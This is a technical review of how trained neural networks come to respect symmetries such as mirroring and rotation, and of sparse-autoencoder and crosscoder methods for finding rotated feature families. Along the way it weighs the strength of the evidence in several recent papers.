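Neurons that do not affect the output can break the symmetry of a layer. In an example from Shahverdi and colleagues, one neuron computes σ(x₁ + x₂) and a second computes σ(2x₁ + 3x₂). The output is −2 times the first neuron's value and does not depend on the second. Swapping the inputs leaves the output unchanged but turns the second neuron's sum into 3x₁ + 2x₂, which no neuron computes, so the layer is not equivariant. Setting the second neuron's incoming weights to zero restores the symmetry without changing the network's function.

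The theorem allows for this by requiring only weak identifiability, meaning that the weights come from a smaller network with identifiable weights by adding blank or duplicate neurons. A researcher should discard neurons that have no effect on the output before looking for gaps in a feature family.

ReLU causes a more serious problem, because it satisfies

σ(x) − σ(−x) = x

GELU does too. A pair of neurons with opposite weights can therefore pass a value through the layer as if the activation function were not there. Consider

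ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−2x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁)

The first pair gives 2x₁ + x₂ and the second subtracts x₁, so the output is x₁ + x₂, which doesn't change when the inputs are swapped. All four neurons affect the output, but the layer contains none of their swapped versions, which would be neurons for x₁ + 2x₂ and x₂.

This network has more neurons than it needs, since two could do the same job, but the problem can also occur in networks with no neurons to spare. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers have at least two neurons has a whole region of identifiable weights. It also shows that some of these architectures have a region where the weights are not identifiable even though no neuron can be removed. The theorem does not determine whether a given trained network lies in either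 region, and equivariant networks are special cases that could fall outside the first.

Shahverdi and colleagues also do not cover skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Most modern networks use them, and they make identifiability harder to establish because they tie the layers together. The theorem also does not determine which hidden action a network will learn. A layer could satisfy it with mirrored pairs of filters, or with only filters that are each their own mirror image.

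The theorem also assumes exact equivariance on every input, whereas training gives approximate equivariance on the data. Bökman and Kahl illustrate why this matters with a hypothetical data set in which every image contains both a shape and its reflection. A network with a single filter that detects the shape in one orientation will treat each image and its mirror image alike, although it has no mirrored filter. Textures such as elephant skin might have the same effect in real photographs, because they usually appear at several orientations at once.

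Limited size can have a similar effect. In another of their examples, a network with one hidden ReLU neuron and no biases has to compute |x|, which is the same for x and −x. If the layers must be equivariant, the network can only output zero. Without this constraint, it can compute ReLU(x), which is right for every positive x and halves the average error. With two hidden neurons, an equivariant network can compute |x| exactly as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

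### Mirrored and negated filters

Shahverdi and colleagues illustrate the theorem with small networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Some networks classified the photographs, and others were autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input. All had four fully connected layers, with 64 filters in the first. The researchers trained them on mirrored copies of the images and, in the second half of training, added a penalty for treating an image and its reflection differently. Training therefore favoured the symmetry more strongly than data augmentation alone would.

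With tanh in the first layer, the filters mostly matched the theory. Some were symmetric from left to right, and others had a mirrored copy or a copy that was both mirrored and negated. A filter can also be its own negated mirror image, as when it subtracts the right half of the picture from the left. Mirroring the picture then reverses the sign of the filter's activation. A search only for mirrored copies would miss the negated ones, which are just as natural with tanh.

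With GELU, many filters had a negated copy that was not mirrored, especially in the autoencoder. The identity σ(x) − σ(−x) = x explains these pairs, because subtracting their two outputs recovers the value from before the activation function. This helps an autoencoder, which has to reproduce the image almost unchanged. Values that bypass the activation function in this way no longer have to transform by permutation, so the network can respect mirroring without having mirrored neurons.

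The researchers also trained an autoencoder whose first layer used attention. This layer had eight "heads", each of which computed weighted averages over patches of the image and had its own way of choosing the weights. The theory treats each head roughly as a neuron, so a symmetry can permute the heads. When the researchers mirrored a picture, the attention patterns of most heads were approximately mirrored too, and the first and fifth heads also swapped patterns. This is a single visual example, and nobody has proved identifiability for deep networks with the usual kind of attention.

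### Averaging a network with its mirror image

Bökman and Kahl conjecture that most convolutional networks trained on mirror-symmetric data end up close to group convolutional networks, which have the symmetry built in. They derive this from an earlier conjecture by Entezari and colleagues, which says that for two networks trained separately on the same data, there is usually a way to renumber the neurons of one so that averaging the two sets of weights gives a network that works about as well as either.

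Now imagine training a network on a sequence of photographs, then training a second one that starts with mirrored versions of all the first network's filters and sees the mirror image of each photograph in the same order. The second network will be an exact mirrored copy of the first at every step. If mirrored photographs are as common as the originals, its training run was just as likely. By the earlier conjecture, some renumbering should bring the mirrored copy close to the original:

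τ(ψ) ≈ Pⱼ ψ Pⱼ₋₁ᵀ

Here ψ holds the filters of layer j, τ mirrors them, and Pⱼ and Pⱼ₋₁ permute the layer's output and input channels. If applying each permutation twice returns every channel to its original place, this is the kernel constraint for mirroring.

Bökman and Kahl tested the idea by averaging each trained network with its renumbered mirror image and measuring the fraction of the original accuracy that was lost. A small drop means the network nearly has the symmetry in every layer. The table gives averages for VGG11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10.

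| How the network was trained | Relative difference between outputs for an image and its reflection | Accuracy lost by averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Without mirrored images | 0.410 | 4.98% |
| With mirrored images | 0.282 | 4.00% |
| Same, with a penalty for asymmetry after the first fifth of training | 0.126 | 1.33% |
| Same, with the penalty throughout | 0.063 | 0.19% |
| Symmetry built in | 0.000001 | 0.09% |

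The networks with the most symmetric outputs were also the most symmetric inside, but the evidence is much weaker for networks that had only data augmentation. Averaging two separately trained networks of that kind reduced performance by 5.08%, while averaging one with its own mirror image reduced it by 4.00%, which is only modestly better. For networks with the penalty throughout, the corresponding figures were 3.73% and 0.19%, a clear difference. Some of the reduction may also come from the method for matching channels, which made mistakes even in networks with built-in symmetry, where the right answer is known.

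Results were similar for ResNet50, a larger network trained on ImageNet. Two standard training recipes gave losses of 3.8% and 5.5%, and adding the penalty reduced the first to 0.5%. Four other networks, trained without labels, had learned to produce similar outputs for altered versions of the same picture, including mirrored ones. Three of them had more symmetric outputs than the networks from the standard recipes, but averaging the four with their mirror images gave losses of 8% to 17%. When training methods differed, the symmetry of a network's output was therefore a poor indicator of how symmetric its hidden layers were.

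Part of the remaining asymmetry came from the width of the images. ResNet50 repeatedly halves the image by keeping every second position, starting from the left edge. If the width is even, as with the usual 224 pixels, it skips the last column, so it keeps different columns when the image is mirrored. With 225 pixels, every layer has an odd width and the problem disappears. For networks trained with the penalty, this change reduced the difference between outputs from 0.07 to 0.002, and the loss caused by averaging fell to less than 0.01%.

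### Which symmetries a Transformer learns most easily

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have skip connections throughout, so the layerwise theorem does not cover them and researchers have to look inside trained ones instead. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* for small Transformers that classify point clouds, which are sets of points on the surface of a three-dimensional object. The networks had two blocks with one attention head each. Their design makes the order of the points irrelevant but includes no other symmetry. The researchers varied the number of transformed copies of each object in the training data.

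Shifts, changes of size, and rotations with or without reflections were the easiest to learn. Combinations, such as rotations with shifts, were harder. Transformations that change angles, such as stretching an object in one direction, were the hardest. On ModelNet10, a collection of objects in ten categories, shifts and changes of size also needed fewer copies than rotations.

The Transformers still struggled with stretching on a second data set, where stretching does not change the correct label. The researchers made this data set to test whether stretching was hard only because it makes a chair look less like a chair. Its classes differ in topology, such as a sphere, a torus and two linked tori, and stretching a torus does not remove its hole.

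A network that has learned to be approximately invariant to rotations and to shifts can be less invariant to the two combined, because the errors can add up. If it were exactly invariant to each, it would also be exactly invariant to both together. Rotations and shifts together also have six degrees of freedom instead of three, so the same number of training copies covers them more thinly.

For the easily learned symmetries, invariance extended beyond the range used in training. After training on rotations of up to 90 degrees, the Transformers remained largely invariant to rotations between 90 and 180 degrees. They also generalised to changes of size outside the training range and, less reliably, to shifts. On rotations, they were nearly as accurate as PointNet, which has modules built to align its input. This suggests that they had learned a general method rather than memorised how each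 object looks from many angles.

### Inner products, landmarks and normalisation

Attention offers a simple method for rotations. For every pair of points, the network computes a score

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ B xⱼ / √d

where xᵢ and xⱼ are lists of d numbers describing the two points and B is a matrix of learned weights. The softmax function then turns the scores for each point i into positive weights that add up to 1, and the point receives a weighted sum of information from all the points.

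If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, each score is proportional to an inner product, which rotations preserve. The attention weights can therefore be exactly invariant to rotation by any angle, which the tanh network for a single point could not achieve.

B does not have to be so special, because softmax ignores any number added to all of a point's scores. Santos-Escriche and colleagues prove that a rotation or reflection R leaves the attention weights unchanged exactly when

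xᵢᵀ (R B Rᵀ − B)(xⱼ − xₖ) = 0

for all points i, j and k. Only differences between scores matter, and only for points that occur in the data. In the trained networks, the attention weights for new objects stayed nearly the same when the objects were rotated. This fits the proposed method but is weak evidence by itself, since a network that always attended equally to every point would also have stable weights.

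For shifts, the evidence is more specific. A network can remove the effect of a shift by subtracting one point, a landmark, from all the others. With points at (2, 1) and (5, 5) and the first as the landmark, the relative positions are (0, 0) and (3, 4), wherever the object is. More generally, let the rows of X be the points, let Λ be the matrix of attention weights, and let T be a matrix with the shift in every row. The weights in each row of Λ add up to 1, so ΛT = T. If the shift doesn't change Λ, then

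(X + T) − Λ(X + T) = X − ΛX

and the shift cancels.

A network could also do this by subtracting the average of all the points, or by using only each point's near neighbours, as a convolution does. The attention weights in the first block fit neither alternative. In the examples the researchers examined, all the attention went to a single point, often the same one for every shifted copy of an object. The attention output also pointed roughly opposite to the values carried by the skip connection, as subtraction requires.

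The cancellation works only if the network uses the same landmark before and after the shift. It could do this by using the point furthest in some fixed direction, because a shift moves all points equally. Rotating the object would generally change which point that is. If the networks use landmarks like this, it would help explain why rotations and shifts together are harder for them than either alone.

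LayerNorm is the component that helps with changes of size. This standard step subtracts the average from each point's list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) become the same list. But the skip connection goes around LayerNorm and carries the original size forward. In the second block of the trained networks, the attention outputs were much larger than the values on the skip connection, so the original size made little difference to the sum of the two.

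A network without skip connections does not have this problem. Santos-Escriche and colleagues prove that if scaling the input by a factor c leaves the attention weights unchanged, a stack of attention layers scales its output by c. The highest-scoring class, and therefore the prediction, stays the same.

The researchers also trained reduced networks containing only the parts that each method needs. Attention with LayerNorm was enough to learn invariance to size. For shifts, the reduced network learned to be both accurate and invariant only with skip connections, as expected if it has to subtract the landmark from the original positions.

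These reduced networks show that the methods can work, but not that the full networks depend on the methods. Santos-Escriche and colleagues leave interventions on the full networks to future work. One such intervention could force the attention onto a different landmark for the shifted copy of an object. If the network relies on subtraction, its prediction should then no longer be invariant.

They also trained Transformers on an equivariant task, predicting the direction in which an object's surface faces at each point. If the attention weights are invariant, the layer is equivariant as long as the values, which attention sums, rotate with the object. This is guaranteed for every possible input only if the weight matrix that produces the values is a multiple of the identity, and the learned matrices were not. On the test objects, however, the inner products between values barely changed under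 rotation, as expected if the values did rotate. Someone who examined only the weights would have concluded that the layer was not equivariant.

### Symmetry types inside a model of atoms

A growing number of scientific models, including AlphaFold 3, learn rotation symmetry from rotated data. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (Domina, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) examines the Point-Edge Transformer (PET), which predicts the energy of a group of atoms, the forces on them and the stress in the material. When the atoms rotate, the energy should stay the same and the forces should rotate with them. The typical equivariance error was 10% of the model's total error for energy, 31% for forces and 26% for stress.

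The model's symmetry error is small compared with its other errors, but the symmetry it learned is far from exact. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) scored many interatomic potentials for equivariance. Those with built-in rotation symmetry scored above 0.98, while PET and others that have to learn it scored close to 0.

Domina and colleagues split PET's activations into irreducible representations by recording how each activation varies as the atoms rotate. The part that stays constant behaves like a scalar, the part that varies like one component of a rotating arrow behaves like a vector, and finer variations belong to higher orders. This split works for any activation, whether or not the layer is equivariant, so it describes the kinds of information in a layer without testing the layer's symmetry.

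The network's inputs are the distances between atoms, which are scalars, and the arrows between them, which are vectors. The attention layers combine these into higher-order features. The final hidden layer still contains many kinds of information that the predictions do not need, and the last set of weights filters out most of these. For about the first 20 passes through the training data, even the predicted forces behaved mainly like scalars. They then switched quite suddenly to behaving like vectors.

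This analysis also predicts where a feature cannot be. The researchers trained PET on a quantity that changes sign in a mirror but not under rotation, like the difference between a left and a right hand. Computing it requires combining at least three arrows. The early layers process one arrow at a time, so they cannot contain such a feature, and none appeared there. The later layers also lacked it for about 120 passes through the data, and the error hardly fell in that time. Then the feature appeared in all the later layers and the error dropped steeply.

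When the target was of much higher order, the standard network did not learn the task in 2,000 passes and ended up predicting zeros. Its equivariance error still fell, because zero is the same in every orientation. The network learned the task once the researchers supplied higher-order inputs.

### Symmetric averages of asymmetric networks

People often average the predictions of several networks (an ensemble) because the average tends to be more accurate. In *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024), Nordenfors and Flinth prove that such an average can be exactly equivariant even if no single network is. Gerken and Kessel had shown this earlier that year for infinitely wide networks.

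For example, let network A compute ReLU(x₁) and network B compute ReLU(x₂). Swapping x₁ and x₂ changes each network's output, but the average of the two outputs, ½ReLU(x₁) + ½ReLU(x₂), stays the same.

The proof starts from the fact that transforming a network's input has the same effect as transforming its weights and then its output. If f_A is the network with weights A, then

f_A(gx) = g f_{g⁻¹A}(x)

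Suppose the random starting weights are as likely to be A as any transformed version of A. This is true of the usual Gaussian initialization if the architecture permits the transformed weights. Training on randomly transformed data affects all these versions in the same way, so they remain equally likely at every step. Averaging over all possible networks then gives the same result for A and g⁻¹A, and the equation becomes the definition of equivariance.

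The result holds throughout training, including at the start, when the weights are still random. An equivariant average is therefore not evidence that the individual networks have learned symmetric features.

The theorem concerns an average over infinitely many networks. To see how well it holds for a finite number, Nordenfors and Flinth trained 1,000 small convolutional networks on handwritten digits rotated by random quarter-turns. For each test image, they counted how many of the four orientations the ensemble labeled the same as the upright one. The average was 3.97 out of 4 for digits and 3.89 for CIFAR-10 photographs, which are very different from the training data.

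Another ensemble used filters whose shape changes under a quarter-turn, which violates one of the theorem's conditions. It scored 3.91 on digits and 3.66 on photographs. The ensemble was less symmetric, as expected, but its scores were closer to 4 than the theory can explain.

Symmetric averages are consistent with the theorem about layers, because networks A and B together form one wider network with two hidden neurons, and swapping the inputs swaps these neurons. The twin of A's neuron is in B, so a researcher who studied only A would not find it, even if the ensemble's predictions were perfectly symmetric.

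## Dictionary learning that is given the symmetry

A plain sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns from a large collection of activation vectors, with no labels showing which ones come from the same photograph at different rotations. Researchers who know the symmetry can supply this information during training. This could stop the SAE from learning the same feature many times over, and could automate the grouping of features into families, a task Olah and colleagues did by hand for InceptionV1.

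### Many directions for one feature

Suppose a layer represents a curve's angle with two neurons, so that a curve at angle θ gives the activations (cos θ, sin θ). Curves at all angles then form a circle in activation space. An SAE's latents cannot be negative, but four of them, pointing right, up, left and down, can reconstruct every point on the circle. A curve at 30 degrees becomes 0.87 of "right" plus 0.5 of "up", so two latents are active and neither stands for a 30-degree curve. Any other pair of perpendicular axes would work equally well.

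SAE training also penalises activity, commonly by adding up the latents' activations, which gives 0.87 + 0.5 = 1.37 here. A latent pointing at exactly 30 degrees would reconstruct the same curve with a penalty of 1. The penalty therefore favours adding a direction for each orientation. Erdogan and Lucic note that the sparsest solution has one latent per transformation for every equivariant feature.

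In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points on a circle. The loss kept falling slightly as more latents divided the circle into smaller arcs, which the researchers call tiling, and it levelled off only after dozens of latents. They worry that an SAE might tile a common feature instead of learning rarer ones. In one simulation, a single feature of this kind took up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

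The problem may be milder in real networks, where features also vary in strength. When the distance of the points from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs gained almost nothing from having more than about two latents per dimension, which is the right-up-left-down solution. This is probably because a latent fires when the activations reach far enough in its direction. With a threshold of 0.9, it fires for curves of strength 1 within about 26 degrees of its direction, for curves of strength 2 within 63 degrees, and never for curves of strength 0.5, so it can't pick out a narrow range of angles. The SAE wastes fewer latents, but they match no particular orientation.

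Michaud and colleagues also trained an SAE with 7,680 latents on the layer of InceptionV1 that contains the curve detectors. A meaningful fraction of the latents pointed in almost the same direction as their nearest neighbour. This could be tiling, but it could also be duplication, which this kind of training does little to discourage.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that real SAEs often do something between the two solutions. They built artificial data from curved shapes in a 128-dimensional space and varied how many latents could be active at once. When very few could be active, unrelated shapes shared latents. With about four, a compact group of latents spanned each shape. With more, many redundant latents fired for each point. A low reconstruction error did not guarantee an orderly set of latents, so a researcher looking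 for the rotated copies of a feature in a plain SAE might find a full set, a pair of axes or a jumble.

### Sparse coding with the transformations written in

SAEs are closely related to sparse coding, an older method that describes each image as a sum of a few learned templates. *The Statistical Inefficiency of Sparse Coding for Images* (Bergstra, Courville and Bengio, 2011) pointed out that the templates are mostly copies of one edge detector at different positions, sizes and orientations. Its alternative method learns a single filter and generates the other templates by shifting, turning and stretching it. On small photographs, this method needed about half as many active coefficients as ordinary sparse coding to reach the same reconstruction error. It could learn the filter from only 100 images, whereas ordinary sparse coding has to see the edge in many positions. The larger dictionaries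 that ordinary sparse coding learned from 5,000 images contained copies of entire training photographs.

Another approach keeps an ordinary dictionary but adds a separate term for the transformation. *Disentangling images with Lie group transformations and sparse coding* (2020) writes an image as

I = T(s) Φ α

where the columns of Φ are the templates, α says how much of each to use, and T(s) transforms the result. Rotating an image then changes s and leaves α alone, whereas in ordinary sparse coding it changes α in a way that follows no simple rule.

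Shewmake, Miolane and Olshausen (2023), in *Group Equivariant Sparse Coding*, gave each coefficient a place in the group:

I = Σ_g a(g) φ(g)

Here φ(g) is the transformation g applied to one basic template. If h transforms the whole image, the coefficient at g should move to hg, just as the activations of the four arrow neurons move along their list. This may not happen, because the dictionary has more templates than pixels. Many sets of coefficients could therefore reconstruct the same image, and the method of choosing between them might favour some orientations.

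In their model, the coefficients compete by inhibiting one another, by an amount that depends on how much their templates overlap. The overlap between φ(g) and φ(h) depends only on g⁻¹h, because transforming two templates in the same way does not change their overlap. A transformed image therefore leads to the same competition with the labels moved. The researchers prove that the competition has only one solution for each image, so the solution must move in the same way. They demonstrate this on artificial scenes generated from the model itself, in which objects only shift position. A follow-up, *Visual Scene Representation with Hierarchical Equivariant Sparse Coding*, develops the idea for objects made of separately moving parts.

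For any finite group, a designer can add every transformed copy of each template to the dictionary, as *Dictionary Learning under Symmetries via Group Representations* (2023) notes. Continuous groups need other methods. Both cases require a formula for transforming a template. This formula is known for pixels, but we usually don't know how a symmetry acts on a hidden layer's activations.

### Group crosscoders

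A crosscoder is an SAE that uses one set of latents to reconstruct several activation vectors at once. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to study a language model's layers together, so a feature that persists through many layers needs only one latent. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) used activation vectors from transformed copies of an image instead of from different layers.

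The method starts by running the network on every image in an orbit and stacking the resulting activations into one long vector:

x = [a(gI) : g in G]

where a(gI) is the layer's activation vector for the transformed image gI. A layer with n neurons and a group with |G| members give |G| × n numbers. For a convolutional layer, Gorton used the activations at one position and tracked the same point of the picture as it turned.

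The encoder receives only the activations for the untransformed image:

f = ReLU(W_e a(I) + b_e)

The decoder then has to predict the whole stack:

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each latent has a column in W_d, called its dictionary vector, which consists of |G| blocks of n numbers. The block for a quarter-turn gives the latent's contribution to the layer's activations when the image is rotated by 90 degrees. The blocks can differ in any way, so the method doesn't assume that the layer is equivariant. If a network has a detector for upright dogs but none for upside-down ones, the half-turn block contains the layer's usual response to an upside-down dog.

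The encoder needs only one image, so researchers can use the usual methods to generate an image that strongly activates a latent. If the encoder needed the entire orbit, they would have to process every image in the orbit at each step.

Training minimises the squared error of the whole stack plus a penalty on each latent's activation times the length of its dictionary vector. The main version of the crosscoder in Lindsey and colleagues' work instead multiplies the activation by the sum of the lengths of the vector's blocks. For four blocks of length 1, the sum is 4 but the length of the whole vector is √4 = 2. For a single non-zero block of length 1, both are 1. Gorton's penalty is therefore relatively small for the latents of interest here, those active across the whole orbit.

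The group crosscoder keeps the duplicate latents, but its dictionary vectors show how they are related. Curves pointing up and curves pointing right still need different latents because they activate different neurons before any rotation.

### Telling a curve from a line

Consider a layer with seven neurons, under the four quarter-turns. Four neurons respond to curves, one each for curves that bulge up (U), right (R), down (D) and left (L). Two respond to lines, one to vertical (V) and one to horizontal (H), and the last responds to round spots (S). Each letter stands for the activation vector in which only that neuron is active. A perfectly trained group crosscoder would learn dictionary vectors such as these.

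| Latent | No turn | Quarter-turn | Half-turn | Three-quarter-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve bulging up | U | R | D | L |
| Curve bulging right | R | D | L | U |
| Vertical line | V | H | V | H |
| Round spot | S | S | S | S |

A plain SAE would learn only the first column. U and R are at right angles, so the two curves have a cosine similarity of 0, the same as a curve and a line.

With the full blocks, Gorton compares two latents by trying every transformation and keeping the best match:

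S_ij = max over g of cos(f_i, g f_j)

where f_i and f_j are now the dictionary vectors, and g rearranges the blocks of f_j without changing the numbers inside them. For rotations, it moves the blocks round in a circle. The blocks for "curve bulging right" are (R, D, L, U). Moving them one place to the right, with the last going to the front, gives (U, R, D, L), which is the vector for "curve bulging up". The similarity is therefore 1, and the two latents belong to one family. No shift makes a curve match a line, so their similarity stays at 0.

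Comparing the blocks within a single dictionary vector shows the feature's symmetry. The first block's similarities to all four blocks, including itself, are 1, 0, 0, 0 for the curve, 1, 0, 1, 0 for the line and 1, 1, 1, 1 for the spot. So the curve repeats only after 360 degrees, the line repeats after 180, and the spot looks the same after every 90-degree turn.

The choice of group limits which features this test can tell apart. A cross-hatched texture repeats every 90 degrees, so under quarter-turns it would give 1, 1, 1, 1, just as a spot does. With 16 rotations, in steps of 22.5 degrees, the texture would match only at every fourth block, while the spot would match at all 16.

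### Thirty-two versions of each photograph

Gorton trained a group crosscoder on the fifth layer of InceptionV1, using 16 rotations with and without a reflection. With 480 neurons and 32 transformations, each training example had 15,360 numbers. Gorton took ten positions from a central circle in each ImageNet photograph, favouring those with strong activations. Staying within the circle kept the edges of the rotated images from affecting the results. The method reflects a dictionary vector by swapping its rotated and mirrored halves and reversing the order of some blocks, because a mirrored image turns the opposite way.

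Gorton plotted the latents with UMAP, a program that places similar points close together. The latents formed distinct clusters that largely matched the feature families researchers had already named in this layer. The clusters also had some internal order. In the one for small bulges and corners, for example, the latents ranged from curved to angular. A plain SAE trained on the same layer showed structure within the curve detectors, but the boundaries between its families were less obvious.

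Gorton judged the clusters by eye and gave no numerical score for how well they separated. UMAP can also exaggerate the gaps between groups. Gorton also measured similarity differently in the two pictures, comparing the crosscoder's latents by the best match over all 32 transformations but using ordinary cosine similarity for the plain SAE, which has no blocks to rearrange. The clearer clusters could therefore come partly from the similarity measure and not from the new dictionary.

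Gorton describes, without giving results, an earlier method that could distinguish between these explanations. It records how strongly each latent in an ordinary SAE fires on every transformed version of many images, then rearranges the entries within each orbit and compares the resulting lists. If this produced equally clear families, a trained SAE would already contain the necessary information. Gorton preferred the crosscoder because the lists become very long and hard to analyse.

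The analysis of individual symmetries gave the expected result on three latents with decreasing curvature. The curve detectors matched themselves only after a full turn, while the line detector also matched itself after a half-turn. This agreement with geometry is good evidence that the blocks record rotation correctly, but it doesn't show how many of the layer's features have such clean symmetries.

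### One matrix for every feature

Erdogan and Lucic make a stronger assumption about the layer. The usual hypothesis is that activations are approximately a sum of feature directions:

ψ(x) ≈ Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ

where ψ(x) stands for the activations on input x, dᵢ is a feature's direction and zᵢ is its strength. They extend this to transformed inputs by supposing that one matrix M moves all the directions:

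ψ(gᵖx) ≈ Σᵢ zᵢ Mᵖ dᵢ

Here g is a basic transformation, such as a quarter-turn, and p is the number of times it is applied. The transformation changes the directions but not the strengths. In group crosscoder terms, the blocks of a dictionary vector are now d, Md, M²d and M³d, so the first block determines the others.

M can describe a regular change in a layer's activations under rotation even when individual neurons have no rotated copies, as in the layer that stores an arrow's direction in two neurons. Applying M to a feature's direction d also shows the feature's symmetry. A spot satisfies Md = d, a line satisfies M²d = d, and a curve returns to its starting direction only after four applications of M.

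This works directly for groups generated by repeating one transformation, such as a quarter-turn. Adding reflections requires a second matrix, because repeating a quarter-turn never produces a reflection.

An equivariant SAE has an encoder E that should give the same latents for every member of an orbit. A linear decoder D turns these latents into the activations for one standard, or canonical, version of the input, and M then moves the result to the required orientation. The encoder needs two layers because Erdogan and Lucic found that a linear one might fail to become invariant. For example, a linear encoder that ignored rotation could keep only the sum of the four arrow neurons' activations.

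The original version of the work, from November 2025, trains the encoder and decoder with a single loss:

‖ψ(x) − D(E(ψ(gᵖx)))‖²

This loss is zero if the SAE reconstructs the canonical activations from any member of the orbit. The revised version compares this canonical loss with one that encourages the latents to be the same for every member of an orbit, and another that does so for the decoded outputs. All three gave similar results in most tests, so the exact form of the loss seems to matter little.

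Erdogan and Lucic fit M separately, by minimising

‖ψ(gᵖx) − Mᵖψ(x)‖²

so it has no influence on which features the SAE learns. Nothing forces M⁴ to equal the identity, as it should for quarter-turns. They suggest adding this constraint in future work. Researchers could also use it as a check on the matrices already learned.

### How well one matrix predicts the activations

The first test used artificial 64 × 64 images with a simple shape in each quarter. Two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, learned to compress each image into 256 numbers and reconstruct it. The table compares M with a baseline that leaves the activations unchanged, using R², the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for. A perfect prediction scores 1.

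| Network | Activations left unchanged | Fitted M |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.05 | about 0.99 |
| Fully connected | 0.49 | about 0.99 |

These scores need to be compared with the baseline, which uses no matrix. The baseline already predicted half of the variation in the fully connected network's activations, so M added only about 0.5 to R² there, compared with 0.94 in the convolutional network. M still accounted for about 97% of the variation that the baseline missed in the fully connected network. In a network that was already invariant to rotation, the baseline and M would both score close to 1, especially since training starts with M equal to the identity. A high R² would then show only that M had stayed close to the identity.

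The choice of networks also made success likely. An autoencoder has to keep enough information to reconstruct the image in the right orientation, and if its code stays close to the pixels, a quarter-turn will be easy to describe with a matrix. Even raw pixels would score exactly 1. The result therefore supports the extended hypothesis for these networks, but it is weak evidence that they contain meaningful rotated features, and it does not show how well one matrix would work in the later layers of a classifier.

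### From artificial features to blood cells

The revised paper includes a toy model in which the true features are known. Erdogan and Lucic arranged these features in orbits and tested whether each SAE could recover their directions and detect when they were active. The equivariant SAEs reconstructed the data less accurately than the others but were better at both recovery and detection. They did particularly well at detecting a feature from a single latent. The pattern also held for orbits of 8, 16 and 32 features.

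In most of these tests, the researchers fixed the canonical member of each orbit. When they chose it at random for orbits of four, the results became more variable and slightly worse. With 16 features, the average similarity between the learned and true directions was 0.83 to 0.88 across the three versions of the equivariant SAE. Detection from one latent was much less reliable, with scores of 0.55 to 0.73 out of 1. Erdogan and Lucic explain that canonical directions drawn from different orbits are less likely to be at right angles, which makes them harder to separate.

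The toy model tests feature recovery most directly, because it compares the learned directions with the correct ones. But its data have the structure the method assumes, so the test can't show whether real networks have that structure.

For the artificial shapes, the researchers used 180 yes-or-no questions. Some asked whether an image contained a certain shape, and others also specified its orientation, its position or both. They kept only the latents that differed most between "yes" and "no" images, decoded these, and trained a probe on the result. The table shows F1 scores for quarter-turns, averaged over the two small autoencoders and a vision transformer pretrained by others. These scores are for SAEs that could use eight latents per image and probes that used the best four. An F1 score balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

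| Question | Plain SAE | Wider plain SAE | Equivariant SAE (canonical loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this shape present? | 0.664 | 0.659 | 0.734 |
| Is it present in this orientation? | 0.551 | 0.519 | 0.767 |
| Is it present in this position? | 0.289 | 0.283 | 0.430 |
| In this position and orientation? | 0.351 | 0.317 | 0.507 |

All the SAEs in this comparison had two-layer encoders. This matters because in the original version, a two-layer encoder alone improved the plain SAE, which then caught up with the equivariant one in some settings. One of the equivariant SAEs scored highest in 79 of the 80 reported combinations of setting and question. The exception was a question about position, with reflections included and 16 latents for the probe, where the wider plain SAE scored 0.639 and the best equivariant SAE scored 0.599.

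Erdogan and Lucic also ran tests on two scientific data sets, using networks that others had trained. GalaxyMNIST contains images of galaxies in four classes, and its network was trained on a million galaxy images and then another 170,000. MLL23 contains images of single blood cells in 18 classes, and its network was trained on more than 380,000 such cells. The labels in both sets stay the same when an image is rotated or mirrored, so these data sets test whether the latents describe the object well, but not whether M moves features correctly.

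Galaxy images also pose a difficulty because a galaxy has no natural upright position, whereas each artificial shape had a standard orientation before the researchers rotated it. If the stored images of two similar galaxies are at different angles, their canonical activations will differ although their orbits are nearly the same. The output of an encoder that ignored orientation completely would not indicate which of the two activations to reconstruct. The toy model's random choices do not test this problem, because each feature kept the same canonical version throughout a run.

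### Whether the features are more useful

Erdogan and Lucic conclude that the equivariant SAEs find more useful features even though they reconstruct the activations less accurately. This is plausible, because a plain SAE can reduce its error by covering a circle with more and more latents without making the latents easier to interpret. But the evidence outside the toy model comes almost entirely from probes, and the probes did not always receive the same information.

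An equivariant SAE has to apply M the correct number of times to put its reconstruction in the right orientation. That number depends on how far the image has been turned, which the invariant latents are designed not to contain, so the researcher supplies it. In the shapes data, everything in an image turns together, so the number also gives the SAE the orientation of every shape, which the plain SAEs had to extract from the activations.

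The scores fit this explanation. If the probe has access to the rotation, detecting a shape in a given orientation should be about as hard as detecting it in any orientation. The equivariant SAE scored 0.734 when orientation was ignored and 0.767 when it mattered, while the plain SAE dropped from 0.664 to 0.551. Most of the equivariant SAE's apparent advantage on orientation could therefore come from access to the rotation. The comparison that ignores orientation is fairer, and there the advantage was smaller, at 0.07 with four latents and 0.045 with 16.

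About 42% of the images contain any given shape, so a probe that always answered "yes" would have an F1 score of about 0.59. No SAE reached this baseline when the probes used only one latent. The results with four or more latents are therefore more informative than the large ratios between very low scores.

Probes on the network's raw activations often did better than those on any SAE, and Erdogan and Lucic treat them as an upper bound. An SAE can't add information that the activations lack, but it might be useful if it made the information easier to find and explain. A probe score measures this only indirectly. Their main probe for the shapes combined 100 decision trees, so it could extract information from several latents even if no single latent had a clear meaning.

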